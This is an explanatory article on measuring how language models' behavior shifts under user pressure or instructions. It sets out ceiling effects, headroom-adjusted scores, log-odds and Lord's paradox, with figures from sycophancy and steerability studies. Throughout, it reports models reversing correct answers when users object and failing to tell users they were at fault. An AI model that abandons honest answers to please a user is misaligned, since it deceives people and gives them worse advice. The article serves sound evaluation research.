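# Telling real differences in AI models' behavioral shifts from ceiling effects

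## What a behavioral shift is and how a ceiling distorts it

A behavioral shift is the change in an AI model's behavior between a baseline, where the model answers a set of questions undisturbed, and a condition that adds pressure, an instruction or an argument. Researchers use such shifts to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. A model that abandons many of its answers when users object counts as sycophantic, meaning that it tends to please the user rather than judge honestly. Testers usually score the model at baseline and again under pressure, then report the difference, which statisticians call a change score.

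Nearly all of these scores have a maximum and a minimum. No model can agree with users more than 100% of the time. If a model already agrees 90% of the time without pressure, pressure can add at most 10 points, while a model that starts at 50% can rise by up to 50. So a small change score may mean that the model resists pressure, or only that its score had little room to rise. Statisticians call a lack of room at the top a ceiling effect, and at the bottom a floor effect.

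### How researchers measure shifts

In most sycophancy tests, a model answers, a user objects, and the model answers again. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran this test on eleven commercial models with 240 short moral stories, asking each time whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. The share of answers that a model reverses is its flip rate. Models sometimes reverse an answer even without an objection, so Huang and Zhang also replayed each conversation with only the objection removed, as a matched control. The effect of the objection is the flip rate with it minus the flip rate without it. When the user gives a fairly confident opposing opinion, the effect is 38.1 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and 2.9 for Anthropic's sonnet-4.6.

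The effect attributed to a prompt can depend heavily on the choice of control. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) told six small open-weight models that a panel of experts favored a wrong answer, and the models changed 79.4% of their initially correct answers. Repeating the same wrong answer with no speaker named flipped 66.5%, and a plain request to double-check flipped 10.3%. Attributing the wrong answer to experts therefore accounts for about 13 of the 79 points.

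Steerability tests use an instruction instead of an objection. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) put statements such as a commitment to being organized into a model's standing instructions, then asked yes-or-no questions to see how far its answers moved toward that persona. They distinguish an offset baseline from real resistance to steering, but their index, which runs from −1 to 1, divides every model's movement by the full length of the scale. A model whose baseline is already nine-tenths of the way toward a persona can therefore score at most about 0.1 for steering in that direction, however easily it can be steered.

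*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the robustness of models' values by asking them about moral dilemmas and safety questions, having pairs of models debate for ten rounds, and asking again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When the models answered on a scale from 0 to 100 instead, their shifts were closer, at 29.2 points for GPT-5 and 19.1 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Room to move works differently here because the paper measures movement away from a model's opening stance, so a model with a milder opening stance has less room. A model that opens at 55 can move only 55 points, while one that opens at 95 can move 95.

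### Headroom, disposition and chance

Headroom is the distance from the baseline to the end of the scale toward which the tester pushes. Some researchers already build it into their results. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, study fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) rather than pressure in conversation, but they face the same problem: their eight kinds of misbehavior start from very different rates, and they argue that this makes raw differences hard to compare. They divide each change by the headroom:

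(new rate − baseline rate) / (1 − baseline rate)

They then rank eight models by the average. Dividing by headroom matters most where baselines are high. Their models' baseline deception rates ranged from 46% to 70%, and the rate for Google's Gemma-4-31B rose by 42.5% of its headroom. Across that range of baselines, this equals a raw rise of 13 to 23 points.

Most people want such a test to measure the model's disposition, meaning its stable tendency to yield or hold firm under a stated kind of pressure. Nobody can observe a disposition directly. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), which lists sycophancy among its examples, treats dispositions as something to infer from behavior across many prompts and conditions. Near a ceiling, a score becomes poor evidence of disposition because very different tendencies produce almost the same score.

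Log-odds are one way to stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, where rates are squeezed together. For a rate p, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A rate of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.20 and 99% becomes 4.60. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. Log-odds also have no upper limit. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), which is about steering models' internal activations, uses a similar measure. It takes the difference between the model's internal scores for two opposed answers, which equals the log-odds when those are the only two answers available.

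An overall rate also averages over different kinds of stories. Before the main test, Huang and Zhang drew 21 answers per story from each model. A story was settled for a model if all 21 answers matched, and near-boundary if they split. Anthropic's sonnet-5 shifted by 25.5 points overall, but by 17.5 on settled stories and by 91.7 on the ten stories nearest its boundary. Its overall shift therefore depends heavily on how many stories of each kind the test contains.

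Chance also has a less obvious effect, regression to the mean. When a tester picks cases because a noisy score was extreme, the next measurement tends to be less extreme. Suppose a model calls a story "wrong" in 18 draws out of 21, and the tester replays one of the three "acceptable" answers. The model will then tend to return to "wrong" largely regardless of what the user says. Huang and Zhang found this pattern. In nine of ten models, such minority answers reversed by 32.5 to 76.8 points more under an opposing opinion than in the control, almost regardless of what the user's line said. The same thing can happen to a model's overall score. If its baseline was 90% partly by luck, a second run will tend to be lower, and that drop will offset some of any increase caused by the pressure.

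### One example, five readings

Suppose one model, A, agrees with users 50% of the time at baseline and 65% under pressure, while another, B, goes from 90% to 96%. Which model's behavior shifted more?

By subtraction, A shifted more than B, 15 points against 6. But B had only 10 points available, so subtraction would have put A ahead even if B had given way on every remaining question. If we divide by headroom instead, B shifted more, using 6 of its 10 points (60%) while A used 15 of its 50 (30%).

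In log-odds, A rises from 0 to 0.62. B rises from 2.20 to 3.18, a gain of 0.98, so B moves more on this scale as well.

Ratios calculated from the same data rank the two models differently depending on whether we count agreements or disagreements. A's rate of agreement under pressure is 1.30 times its baseline rate and B's is 1.07 times, so A appears to shift more. But A's disagreements fall from 50 in 100 to 35, or 0.70 times the baseline, and B's fall from 10 to 4, or 0.40 times, which makes B's shift look larger.

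| Reading | Model A | Model B | Moved more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw change | +15 points | +6 points | A |
| Share of headroom used | 30% | 60% | B |
| Change in log-odds | +0.62 | +0.98 | B |
| Ratio of agreement rates | 1.30 | 1.07 | A |
| Ratio of disagreement rates | 0.70 | 0.40 | B |

Three of the five readings favor B, but that count overstates the support for B because two of the three are equivalent. The share of headroom used is one minus the ratio of disagreement rates (1 − 0.70 = 0.30 for A, and 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 for B). The arithmetic is correct in every reading, but raw change and share of headroom measure different things. Raw change is how many more answers in 100 end in agreement, while share of headroom is the fraction of the initial disagreement that disappeared. The difference between A's change and B's is what statisticians call a removable interaction, meaning that some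 order-preserving rescaling of the outcome can erase or reverse it. All five readings also treat the four percentages as exact, which they never are in a real test.

The same problem appears in real models. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not hint that the user was at fault. Without any context, Claude Sonnet 4 was sycophantic 36% of the time, GPT 4.1 Mini 73% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 30%. Adding a memory profile, a summary of a user drawn from two weeks of chats, raised these rates by 33, 16 and 45 percentage points, respectively.

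Claude moved twice as far as GPT 4.1 Mini in raw points. As a share of headroom, GPT 4.1 Mini moved further, at 59% against Claude's 52%. In log-odds, Claude again moved further, at about 1.4 against 1.1. Log-odds and share of headroom agree for the invented models but disagree here, so they are not interchangeable corrections for a ceiling. (These figures are approximate because Jain and colleagues estimate the increases by regression.) Gemini ranks first of the three on all five measures, so its position does not depend on which one is used. GPT 5.1 started at 41%, with 59 points of room, so a ceiling does not explain why it showed no significant change.

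### What hangs on the choice

A buyer who wants a model that gives the fewest sycophantic answers under pressure can ignore the shift and compare the pressured scores, where A's 65% is much lower than B's 96%. The shift matters to a buyer who wants to know, for example, whether pushy customers will get different advice from polite ones. *SyPS* (2026) scores a model's baseline sycophancy and its sensitivity to changes in the prompt separately.

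Ceiling effects matter more in certification, because a certificate needs a threshold. Regulators have some interest in tendencies as well as abilities: *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) cites the European Union's AI code of practice as one source that suggests taking account of propensities, or what a system tends to do. Under a rule that allows a shift of at most 10 points under pressure, B would pass and A would fail. Every model with a baseline of 90% or more would also pass, including one that gives way on every question, and a developer could meet the rule by making the model more agreeable to begin with. A limit on the share of headroom used has the opposite defect, because a model that goes from 98% to 99% uses half its headroom by changing one answer in a hundred.

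### Four views and where they part

Researchers and statisticians have four main ways of making the comparison:

- Compare raw changes, because a percentage point stands for the same number of affected answers wherever on the scale it falls.
- Adjust for the baseline, usually with the regression method called analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), and ask whether models with equal baselines would end up at different scores.
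- Change the scale, most often to log-odds, so that movement near the ends counts for more.
- Compare the models item by item, on questions where they start from the same answer or the same degree of certainty.

Published work often mixes them. Hu and Qu report the added effect of the expert panel both as 12.9 points and as an odds ratio of 2.40. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) first scores each of five models on the questions the model answers correctly without pressure, then repeats the comparison on the 126 questions all five get right. The ranking held for single-turn pressure, but it might not hold elsewhere.

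Much of the disagreement is about whether the ceiling explains a small shift at all, which testers can investigate by looking for the traces a ceiling leaves. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies AI graders whose marks drop when they see an earlier score, and checks whether closeness to the top mark accounts for the drops. It finds an average drop of 0.227 even among tasks away from the ceiling, so the ceiling does not fully explain the drops in that study.

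A difference between two models may also be no larger than the noise. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), rewording a set of clinical cases flipped fewer than 9% of the models' decisions on average. Rerunning the original cases word for word flipped 3%, so roughly a third or more of the apparent effect of rewording is variation between runs.

A real difference between models on one test may also disappear on another. Huang and Zhang compared users who state the opposite opinion with users who merely challenge the answer, and found that the models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a reversal between two published benchmarks. Among the models that both covered, Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic on SycEval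 and the least on ELEPHANT. SycEval mainly captures explicit agreement with users' factual claims, while ELEPHANT partly measures whether models side with people whom Reddit users judged at fault.

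## The case for comparing raw changes

The simplest way to compare two models is to subtract each model's rate of agreement with polite users from its rate with pushy users, then compare the differences. For the invented models A and B, the differences are 15 and 6 points. In 10,000 conversations, pushy users would therefore get 1,500 more agreeable answers from A than polite users would, and 600 more from B. A company that could filter out the effect of pushiness would prevent 1,500 such answers in A and 600 in B. The calculation is the same whatever the reason for B's smaller number, and it requires no theory of hidden tendencies.

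### Points can be averaged and split

Raw changes have a practical advantage over log-odds and ratios: the average of the changes on individual questions equals the change in the average. A tester can therefore break the total down by type of question, and a deployer can reassemble it with weights that fit its own users. Huang and Zhang write the overall effect as a weighted sum, where n_b of the N questions fall in group b and shift by Δ_b on average:

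overall effect = Σ (n_b / N) × Δ_b

Settled stories supply about 60% of sonnet-5's overall shift of 25.5 points because there are so many of them. The model shifts by 17.5 points on settled stories and 91.7 points on stories near its boundary. Assuming the ten near-boundary stories are typical, a deployer whose users brought both kinds of question in equal numbers should expect a shift of about 55 points, the average of the two.

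In a second test, Huang and Zhang used arithmetic problems, which have right answers, and checked whether a model that changed its answer had visibly redone the calculation. Under a fairly confident opposing opinion, sonnet-4.6's shift consists of 29.7 points from replies that recalculate and 2.2 from replies that do not. For haiku-4.5 the figures are 12.3 and 51.3. Under pressure, sonnet-4.6 gives up wrong answers far more often than right ones, while haiku-4.5, under the same fairly confident opinion, gives up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Each point is always one changed answer in a hundred, but some of those changes are corrections, so anyone who uses raw changes to measure harm has to count corrections and capitulations separately.

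### What subtraction removes

Suppose a model's score is the sum of a fixed part, such as its default leaning or the strictness of the grader, and the effect of pressure. Subtracting the baseline removes the fixed part even if nobody has measured it. Epidemiologists use the same argument when people differ in stable ways that a study did not record. *Change analysis for intermediate disease markers in nutritional epidemiology* tested it on simulated data. When people were compared at a single moment, the estimates rose from about 1.0 to 1.5 as the hidden differences grew. Relating each person's change in outcome to their change in exposure stayed accurate. Relating the change in outcome to the starting level of exposure did badly and even gave negative estimates.

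*Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* (Tennant, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) makes the opposing case. Much of that criticism doesn't apply to a pressure test, because it is an experiment. The tester decides when to apply the pressure and can replay the same conversation without it, so within one model, the difference between the two runs is a causal effect. But nobody assigns baselines to models at random, so a comparison between two models' effects is still observational. In such a comparison, change scores and baseline adjustment can give contradictory answers, which is known as Lord's paradox. Subtraction also combines the noise in both scores, which is why statisticians argue over how reliable change scores are.

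The matched control is still useful because an unadjusted flip rate would have counted haiku-4.5's instability as sycophancy. When the user had not objected, haiku-4.5 reversed up to 26% of its answers on the arithmetic problems, while sonnet-5, gpt-5-mini and gemini-3.5-flash reversed about 1% or fewer on the hardest problems they were given.

Subtraction cannot remove anything that pressure itself alters. Huang and Zhang asked some questions in two forms, "was the action wrong?" and "was the action acceptable?" A consistent model answers yes to exactly one of them, so any other pattern shows a bias toward "yes" or "no". Without pressure, the bias was at most 6.6 points on the moral stories. Under pressure, it usually moved toward "no", by as much as 26.4 points for sonnet-4.6. Averaging the two forms cancels a constant bias, which is a reason to compare raw changes, but this works only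 while both answers can still move. If one is already at 0% or 100%, part of the bias remains.

The control also determines what the remaining points measure. Besides the plain request to double-check and the wrong answer with no speaker, Hu and Qu tried two other controls. The expert panel's effect is 60 points when compared with six neutral reminder lines, and 22 points when compared with the same wrong answer from speakers labeled only "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on. Both subtractions are correct, but a control isolates a single cause only if that cause is the only difference between it and the pressured run.

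Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found this error in a published comparison. The SycEval benchmark reports that models give in more often when the user objects before the model has answered than when the user objects afterward, and it attributes the gap to timing. But SycEval's early objections always name an alternative answer, while the two mildest kinds of late objection do not. Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that names an answer. On the small open model Qwen2.5-3B, early objections raised the rate of following the user by 31.4 points in the original comparison. Naming an answer contributed +45.7 points to that gap, and timing contributed −14.3. With naming held fixed, early objections were less effective than late ones, and the same reversal appeared in three of the five combinations of model and task that they tested.

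### The steerability index is a raw change

Some metrics that look more elaborate turn out to be subtraction. Miehling and colleagues define their steerability index with the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form (order 1) is the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another. For steering toward a persona, the index is

[W(baseline, top) − W(steered, top)] / W(top, bottom)

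Here "baseline" and "steered" are the model's estimated distributions of behavior before and after the instruction. "Top" is the distribution the model would have if every answer fitted the persona, and "bottom" is the distribution it would have if none did.

Each distribution is a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that represents the estimated share of answers fitting the persona. All of them rest on roughly the same total weight of answers, so when one has a higher mean than another, the whole curve lies further to the right. Probability then travels in one direction only, and the order-1 distance is just the difference between the means. Write m₀ for the baseline mean, m₁ for the steered mean, and T and B for the means at the top and bottom. The index becomes

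[(T − m₀) − (T − m₁)] / (T − B) = (m₁ − m₀) / (T − B)

T drops out of the numerator, and T − B is close to 1 for every model, so the index is the raw change divided by a nearly constant number. A high baseline therefore limits how far the index can rise. Meta's llama-3-8b-instruct starts at 0.99 on political liberalism, so its index has almost no room to rise.

Miehling and colleagues describe the index as movement relative to how far the model could have been steered, and say it allows "a uniform comparison of steerability across models and dimensions". The first description would fit a formula that divided by the remaining room, but their formula doesn't do that. To help readers tell a skewed baseline from resistance, they publish each model's baseline on 32 traits and plot the index against the number of steering statements. They note that Microsoft's phi-3-mini starts so near the top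 on openness that it has little room to move higher. If a model has room to move but its index stays flat as statements are added, resistance is the better explanation.

Their example of asymmetry does not make that distinction. They report that many models move more easily away from utilitarianism than toward it. But all six models start between 0.74 and 0.94 on that trait, so each has at least about three times as much room to move down as up. The averages for three of the models, after a single steering statement, show where the ceiling matters and where it does not:

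| Model | Mean baseline | Room up | Index up | Room down | Index down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-3-8b-instruct | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| granite-7b-lab | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.16 |

(The comparison is rough, because the baselines average all 32 traits and the indices average four categories of them. The table shows downward movement as a positive number.)

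Llama moves two and a half times as far down as up, but it uses nearly nine-tenths of its room upward and about three-quarters of its room downward. Its larger downward shift may be entirely a ceiling effect. Phi-3-mini has the same average baseline as Llama but moves about half as far in both directions, and IBM's granite-7b-lab has more room upward than either but moves least. Raw change therefore gives a sensible ranking of the three models, and correcting for headroom would not reverse it.

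The paper has since appeared at a 2025 computational linguistics conference. Miehling's later software toolkit, *AI Steerability 360* (2026), compares steering methods on tasks users define.

Researchers who steer a model's internal activations also subtract, but on a scale like log-odds. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) subtracts the score without steering from the score with it. It also counts how often steering pushes an answer the wrong way, which an average can hide. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* fits a line through the average scores at several steering strengths and reports the slope. The starting level changes the line's height but not its slope, so it drops out as it does in subtraction.

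### Scores that ignore the baseline

Other tests use an endpoint score, which measures where the model ends up without subtracting where it began. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) had seven models write statements in the voice of a persona, such as a political liberal who supports more military spending. GPT-4 then judged which side of the issue each statement supported, and the steerability score was the percentage on the persona's side. Chen, He and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *STEER-BENCH*, checking steered answers against labels for the norms of contrasting Reddit communities.

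Suppose two models both reach 95% on such a test, one from a default of 20% and the other from 80%. Their raw changes are 75 and 15 points. A user who asked for the persona has no reason to care about this difference, and the endpoint score is rightly the same for both models. Liu and colleagues also found that a model's default answer to a survey question barely predicted how well they could steer it on that issue (R² = 0.018, so defaults explained about 2% of the variation). If final scores hardly depend on where models start, then a change score mostly reflects the starting point. Their evidence is limited, though, because the defaults came from multiple-choice questions and the final scores from free writing, and a model may answer differently in the two formats.

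For sycophancy, the endpoint is a less useful measure of what pressure does because it includes agreement the model would have offered anyway. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports both kinds of score as sycophancy. Its "Mirroring" test reports the difference that the user's position makes, while several of its other tests report the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the sycophantic reply. A model that flatters everyone equally could score near zero on the first and near 100% on the others.

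### Prompt sensitivity has a ceiling too

*SyPS* puts each situation to a model in eight wordings. One is neutral, and the others add elements such as emotional distress, a plea for reassurance or a request for independent judgment. Each reply gets a label of 1 if it is sycophantic and 0 if not. The prompt-sensitivity score is the share of the 28 pairs of wordings whose labels differ, averaged over situations. If s of the eight replies are sycophantic, a situation scores s(8 − s)/28. The score is 0.25 when one reply differs from the other seven, and it reaches its maximum of 0.57 when the replies split evenly.

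This score depends on the model's overall rate of sycophancy. If each reply were independently labeled sycophantic with probability p, two labels would differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.50 at p = 0.5 but only 0.095 at p = 0.95. A model with 95% sycophantic replies can score at most 0.10, which happens when two-fifths of the situations have exactly one reply that isn't sycophantic.

Llama-3.2-3B agreed with 50.3% of a set of unsupported statements under the neutral wording and had a sensitivity score of 0.234. That score is less than half of what random answers with the same agreement rate would produce, so the model's answers depend a good deal on the statement itself. But a model with an average agreement rate of 95% could not reach 0.234, however easily users swayed it. A ceiling would therefore produce high baseline sycophancy with low sensitivity, the same pattern that *SyPS*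 interprets as stable affirmation of the user.

*SyPS* acknowledges that its score ignores direction and equals zero for any model that never varies, and recommends reading it alongside the baseline and the signed changes, which are ordinary raw changes and easier to interpret. In one check, a plea for reassurance raised agreement with unsupported statements by 22.4 points, and a request for independent judgment lowered it by 19.6. The sensitivity score counts both changes as instability, although the second is an improvement. The eight wordings also all differ, so there is no matched control to show how many labels would change by chance.

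### Equal points, unequal dispositions

The main objection to comparing raw changes is that the same number of points can come from very different tendencies to yield. An average can also understate an effect when some models are at a floor or ceiling. Huang and Zhang tested whether a model holds its position better under pressure when its earlier answer includes a written rationale instead of a bare verdict. Across nine models, the rationale reduced the effect of pressure by an average of 3.1 points. Four of the nine had hardly moved even with the bare verdict, so there was little for a rationale to reduce. Among the other five, the reduction was 6.3 points. The 3.1-point average is accurate for the nine models as a group, but it is a poor estimate of what a rationale does for a model that pressure can move.

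Defenders of raw changes can reply that a deployer may not care about tendencies. If a hospital wants to know how many more patients will get bad advice because they argued with the chatbot, the change in percentage points fully answers the question, and rescaling it would only make it harder to use. This is right as long as the tested questions resemble the ones patients will ask and the model stays the same. But if the developer retrained model B and its baseline fell from 90% to 50%, they couldn't tell from the old 6-point shift whether pressure would now add 6 points, 15 or 30. Predicting that requires some idea of the tendency behind the score.

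A tester who suspects a floor or ceiling can sometimes switch to a task with more room for change and still compare changes in percentage points. Gupta and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, which had not shown the timing reversal on multiple-choice questions. The model caved to the ordinary late objection in only 4.7% of cases on those questions, which left little room for early objections to lower the rate. They repeated the test with free-form answers, and the model caved 35.6% of the time. Early objections still did not reduce caving, so lack of room probably does not explain why the reversal was missing.

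## The case for adjusting for the baseline, and Lord's paradox

If a high baseline leaves a model little room to move, it seems fairer to compare models that have the same baseline. Models seldom do, so statisticians use analysis of covariance (ANCOVA) to estimate how they would compare if they did. ANCOVA fits a straight line relating pressured scores to baseline scores for each model, with the same slope for all of them. The vertical gap between two lines is the adjusted difference.

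In randomized trials, ANCOVA and change scores estimate the same effect, and statisticians usually prefer ANCOVA because it is more precise. For groups that existed before the study began, such as AI models, the two methods can give contradictory results, a problem known as Lord's paradox.

### Lord's dining halls

Frederic Lord, a testing theorist at the Educational Testing Service, described the contradiction in 1967 with an invented example. *Lord's Paradox Revisited*, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2016), reprints it in full. A university wants to know how its dining hall food affects students' weight, and whether the effect differs between the sexes. It weighs every student in September and again in June. Many students gain or lose weight over the year, but the women's weights have the same average and spread in June as in September, and so do the men's.

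The first statistician compares the averages, sees no change in either group, and concludes that nothing suggests a different effect on men and women. The second uses ANCOVA and finds that, among men and women who weighed the same in September, the men are heavier in June. He concludes that men gained more once starting weight is taken into account. These conclusions conflict, but Lord could find no fault in either calculation. He concluded that no statistical procedure can be counted on to allow properly for preexisting differences between groups.

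### Why the two answers differ

Two hypothetical AI models, C and D, can reproduce Lord's example. Each answers 100 yes-or-no questions twice, first without pressure from the user and then with it. C agrees with the user 60 times in both rounds, and D agrees 40 times in both.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed at baseline | 60 | 40 |
| Of these, still agreed under pressure | 48 (80%) | 28 (70%) |
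| Disagreed at baseline | 40 | 60 |
| Of these, agreed under pressure | 12 (30%) | 12 (20%) |
| Total agreeing under pressure | 60 | 40 |

Neither model's overall agreement rate changed, so subtraction shows no difference between their shifts. ANCOVA compares questions on which the models started with the same answer. Where they first agreed with the user, C still agrees 80% of the time and D 70%. Where they first disagreed, C now agrees 30% of the time and D 20%. In both cases, C ends up agreeing 10 percentage points more often than D.

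The slope, b, measures how strongly the baseline answer predicts the pressured one. For C, agreement under pressure is 50 points higher on questions where it first agreed than on the others (80% against 30%). The gap is also 50 points for D, so b = 0.5. Write X for a model's mean score at baseline and Y for its mean under pressure:

difference in change = (Y_C − Y_D) − (X_C − X_D) = 20 − 20 = 0

ANCOVA difference = (Y_C − Y_D) − b(X_C − X_D) = 20 − 0.5 × 20 = 10

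Subtracting the first line from the second leaves (1 − b)(X_C − X_D), which here is 0.5 × 20 = 10. The medical statistician Stephen Senn derives the disagreement the same way in *Rothamsted Statistics meets Lord's Paradox* (2018). The two methods agree only if the baselines are equal or b is 1, and b is usually below 1 because people and models are not perfectly consistent.

C comes out ahead of D from both starting points but level overall because more of its answers start as agreement (60 against D's 40), and those answers can only stay the same or switch to disagreement. A result that holds in every subgroup is sure to hold for the whole only when the subgroups are the same size in both groups. Pearl traces the sense of paradox to the reasonable belief that it must always hold.

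The problem also arises in real data. Xiao, Higgins and Kasim (2017), in *An Empirical Unravelling of Lord's Paradox*, reanalyzed 50 outcomes from 34 educational projects in England, most of them randomized. When the groups differed substantially at baseline, the choice of method changed the size of the estimated effect and sometimes its sign. Eight of the 50 outcomes had baseline gaps above 0.2 standard deviations. The gap between C and D is about 0.4 standard deviations.

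### Can both statisticians be right?

Holland and Rubin point out in *On Lord's Paradox* that both statisticians' conclusions are true as descriptions, but that as causal claims each depends on an assumption Lord's data cannot test, because no student ate anywhere else. Wainer and Brown (2004) spell out the two assumptions in *Two Statistical Paradoxes in the Interpretation of Group Differences*. The first statistician has to assume that on some other diet, each student would have weighed the same in June as in September. The second has to assume that June weight on the other diet would have been a straight-line function of September weight, with the same line for everyone in a group.

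Pearl thinks a diagram of causes can do more than this. In Lord's story, sex affects starting weight, which in turn affects final weight, and sex also affects final weight by other routes. The first statistician estimated the total effect of sex on weight gain. The second estimated the direct effect, which leaves out whatever passes through starting weight. Both were right, about different quantities. If a is the effect of group on baseline and d is the direct effect, Pearl's formula in the present notation is

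total effect on change = d − a(1 − b)

For C and D, this is 10 − 20 × 0.5 = 0, because the difference in baselines exactly cancels the real direct effect of 10 points.

Pearl reaches a different verdict on a version by Wainer and Brown, in which two dining rooms serve different diets and heavier students tend to choose room B. Here starting weight influences both the choice of diet and the final weight. That makes it a confounder, so any estimate of the diet's effect has to adjust for it. The second statistician is right and the first is wrong, as long as nothing unmeasured influences both the choice of room and the final weight. The scatterplots in the two stories can be identical, so the dietician could not work out which verdict applies from data on weights alone, however much there was.

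Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2026), in *Lord's 'paradox' explained*, distinguish three reasons why a measurement changes. Endogenous change follows from the starting value, random change is passing noise, and exogenous change is everything else. Only exogenous change can be influenced by other causes, so they argue that both statisticians should have wanted to measure it, and they reject the idea that the two were answering different questions. ANCOVA tries to isolate exogenous change by subtracting b times the baseline. A change score subtracts the whole baseline, which is too much by (1 − b) times the baseline. If the groups' average baselines differ, the excess differs too and can shrink or reverse the estimated effect.

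This criticism is stronger for body weight than for pressure tests. Part of a student's weight change since September would have happened on any diet, but a pressure test with a matched control already removes whatever change would have happened without the pressure.

### When subtraction goes wrong

*Change from baseline and analysis of covariance revisited* (Senn, 2006) gives the clearest argument for ANCOVA. Senn imagines a blood pressure trial that accepts only patients with a reading of exactly 95 or 105. Two-thirds of the patients at 95 get the drug and one-third get the control, and the proportions are reversed at 105. The drug group therefore starts 3.3 points lower on average than the control group. But assignment within each level is random, so comparing drug and control separately at each level gives a fair estimate. ANCOVA averages those two comparisons.

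Now suppose the drug does nothing and b is 0.5. Half the baseline gap persists, so the drug group ends 1.7 points lower. ANCOVA subtracts half the baseline gap and correctly gives zero. Change scores subtract all of it, so the drug appears to raise blood pressure by 1.7 points.

Under Senn's general rule, the right method depends on the gap that would appear at the end if the treatments had the same effect. Subtraction is right if that gap equals the baseline gap, and ANCOVA is right if it equals b times the baseline gap. Senn could think of many experiments that satisfy the ANCOVA condition, but none that satisfy only the subtraction condition and still support a causal conclusion. He challenged readers to design one. The closest he came was assigning diets by a permanent trait such as sex, but that design requires assuming that the original gap would have lasted without the diets, and it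 can't separate the effect of diet from the effect of sex. He concluded that with groups like Lord's, ANCOVA will often be biased and subtraction almost certainly will be.

### Noise in the baseline

Noise in the baseline score flattens the slope, so measurement error could cause part of the disagreement between change scores and ANCOVA. In Tennant and colleagues' simulation of Lord's example, sex has a true direct effect of 6.0 kg on final weight. Change scores give an estimate of 0.0 kg, while ANCOVA gives 6.0 kg if the baseline weights are exact and 7.8 kg if they contain measurement error. Averaging two noisy baseline measurements lowers the ANCOVA estimate to 7.0 kg.

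Correcting b for noise requires an assumption about whether the groups truly differ at baseline, as Van Breukelen (2013) shows in *ANCOVA Versus CHANGE From Baseline in Nonrandomized Studies*. If they do, the correction gives the change-score result; if they don't, it gives the ANCOVA result. Suppose C and D have a slope of 0.5 only because half the variation in their baseline answers is noise. If the 20-point baseline gap between them is real, the corrected slope is 1 and the adjusted difference falls from 10 points to 0. If the gap is partly luck, ANCOVA is right to subtract only part of it.

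When two AI models have each answered thousands of questions, a 20-point gap between them is very unlikely to be luck. Subtraction is then the better method, but only to the extent that noise flattened the slope. Pressure might also have flattened it by changing which questions a model agrees on. Repeating the baseline run would show how much of the inconsistency was there without pressure.

### Yes-or-no answers

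Lord's example uses weights, whereas many sycophancy tests record a yes or a no. Van Breukelen (2026), in *Correcting for a Baseline Difference in Group Comparisons on a Binary Outcome*, shows that the paradox also arises with binary outcomes. The counterpart of ANCOVA is then a logistic regression of the final answer on group and baseline answer. One simple way to analyze change is to discard everyone whose answer stayed the same, then compare the groups' ratios of no-to-yes switches to yes-to-no switches.

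Models C and D each switch toward agreement 12 times and away from it 12 times, so the analysis of change shows no difference between them. But in the logistic regression, C's odds of agreeing are 1.71 times D's for either starting answer. Moving to log-odds therefore does not remove the paradox by itself.

Van Breukelen also constructed data sets with 1,000 people per group. When the two groups started at different levels and changed in parallel on the log-odds scale, adjusting for the baseline gave an odds ratio of 2, while the analysis of change showed no effect. When the groups converged, adjusting for the baseline showed no effect, while the analysis of change showed a large effect.

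Both patterns appeared in a real study of smoking among Dutch schoolchildren, some of whom received tailored prevention letters. The group that received letters had fewer smokers at baseline. Five months later, adjusting for the baseline showed a significant effect (p = 0.031), while the analysis of change did not (p = 0.99). Four months after that, measured against the same baseline, only the analysis of change was significant (p = 0.025), and it favored the children who received no letters, because the two groups had converged. The contradictions weakened once Van Breukelen accounted for similarities among children in the same school, but one between the second and third measurements remained.

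He concludes that neither method is guaranteed to be right for pre-existing groups. Subtraction is right only if the groups would have changed equally without the treatment, and groups that already differ have presumably changed differently in the past. When results are contradictory, he recommends, among other things, repeating the study with several baselines or several control groups to test whether the groups change equally when left alone.

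### Testers can randomize pressure but not model identity

That advice is hard to follow with schoolchildren, but with AI models it takes only another run. If C and D answer the questions again with no pressure, and their developers have not altered them since the first run, the gap should still be about 20 points. Senn's condition for subtraction then holds, and a comparison of two fixed models comes close to meeting his challenge. The tester controls the pressure, so its effect within each model is causal. The difference between the two effects only describes these two models and is not the effect of a treatment that turned one into the other.

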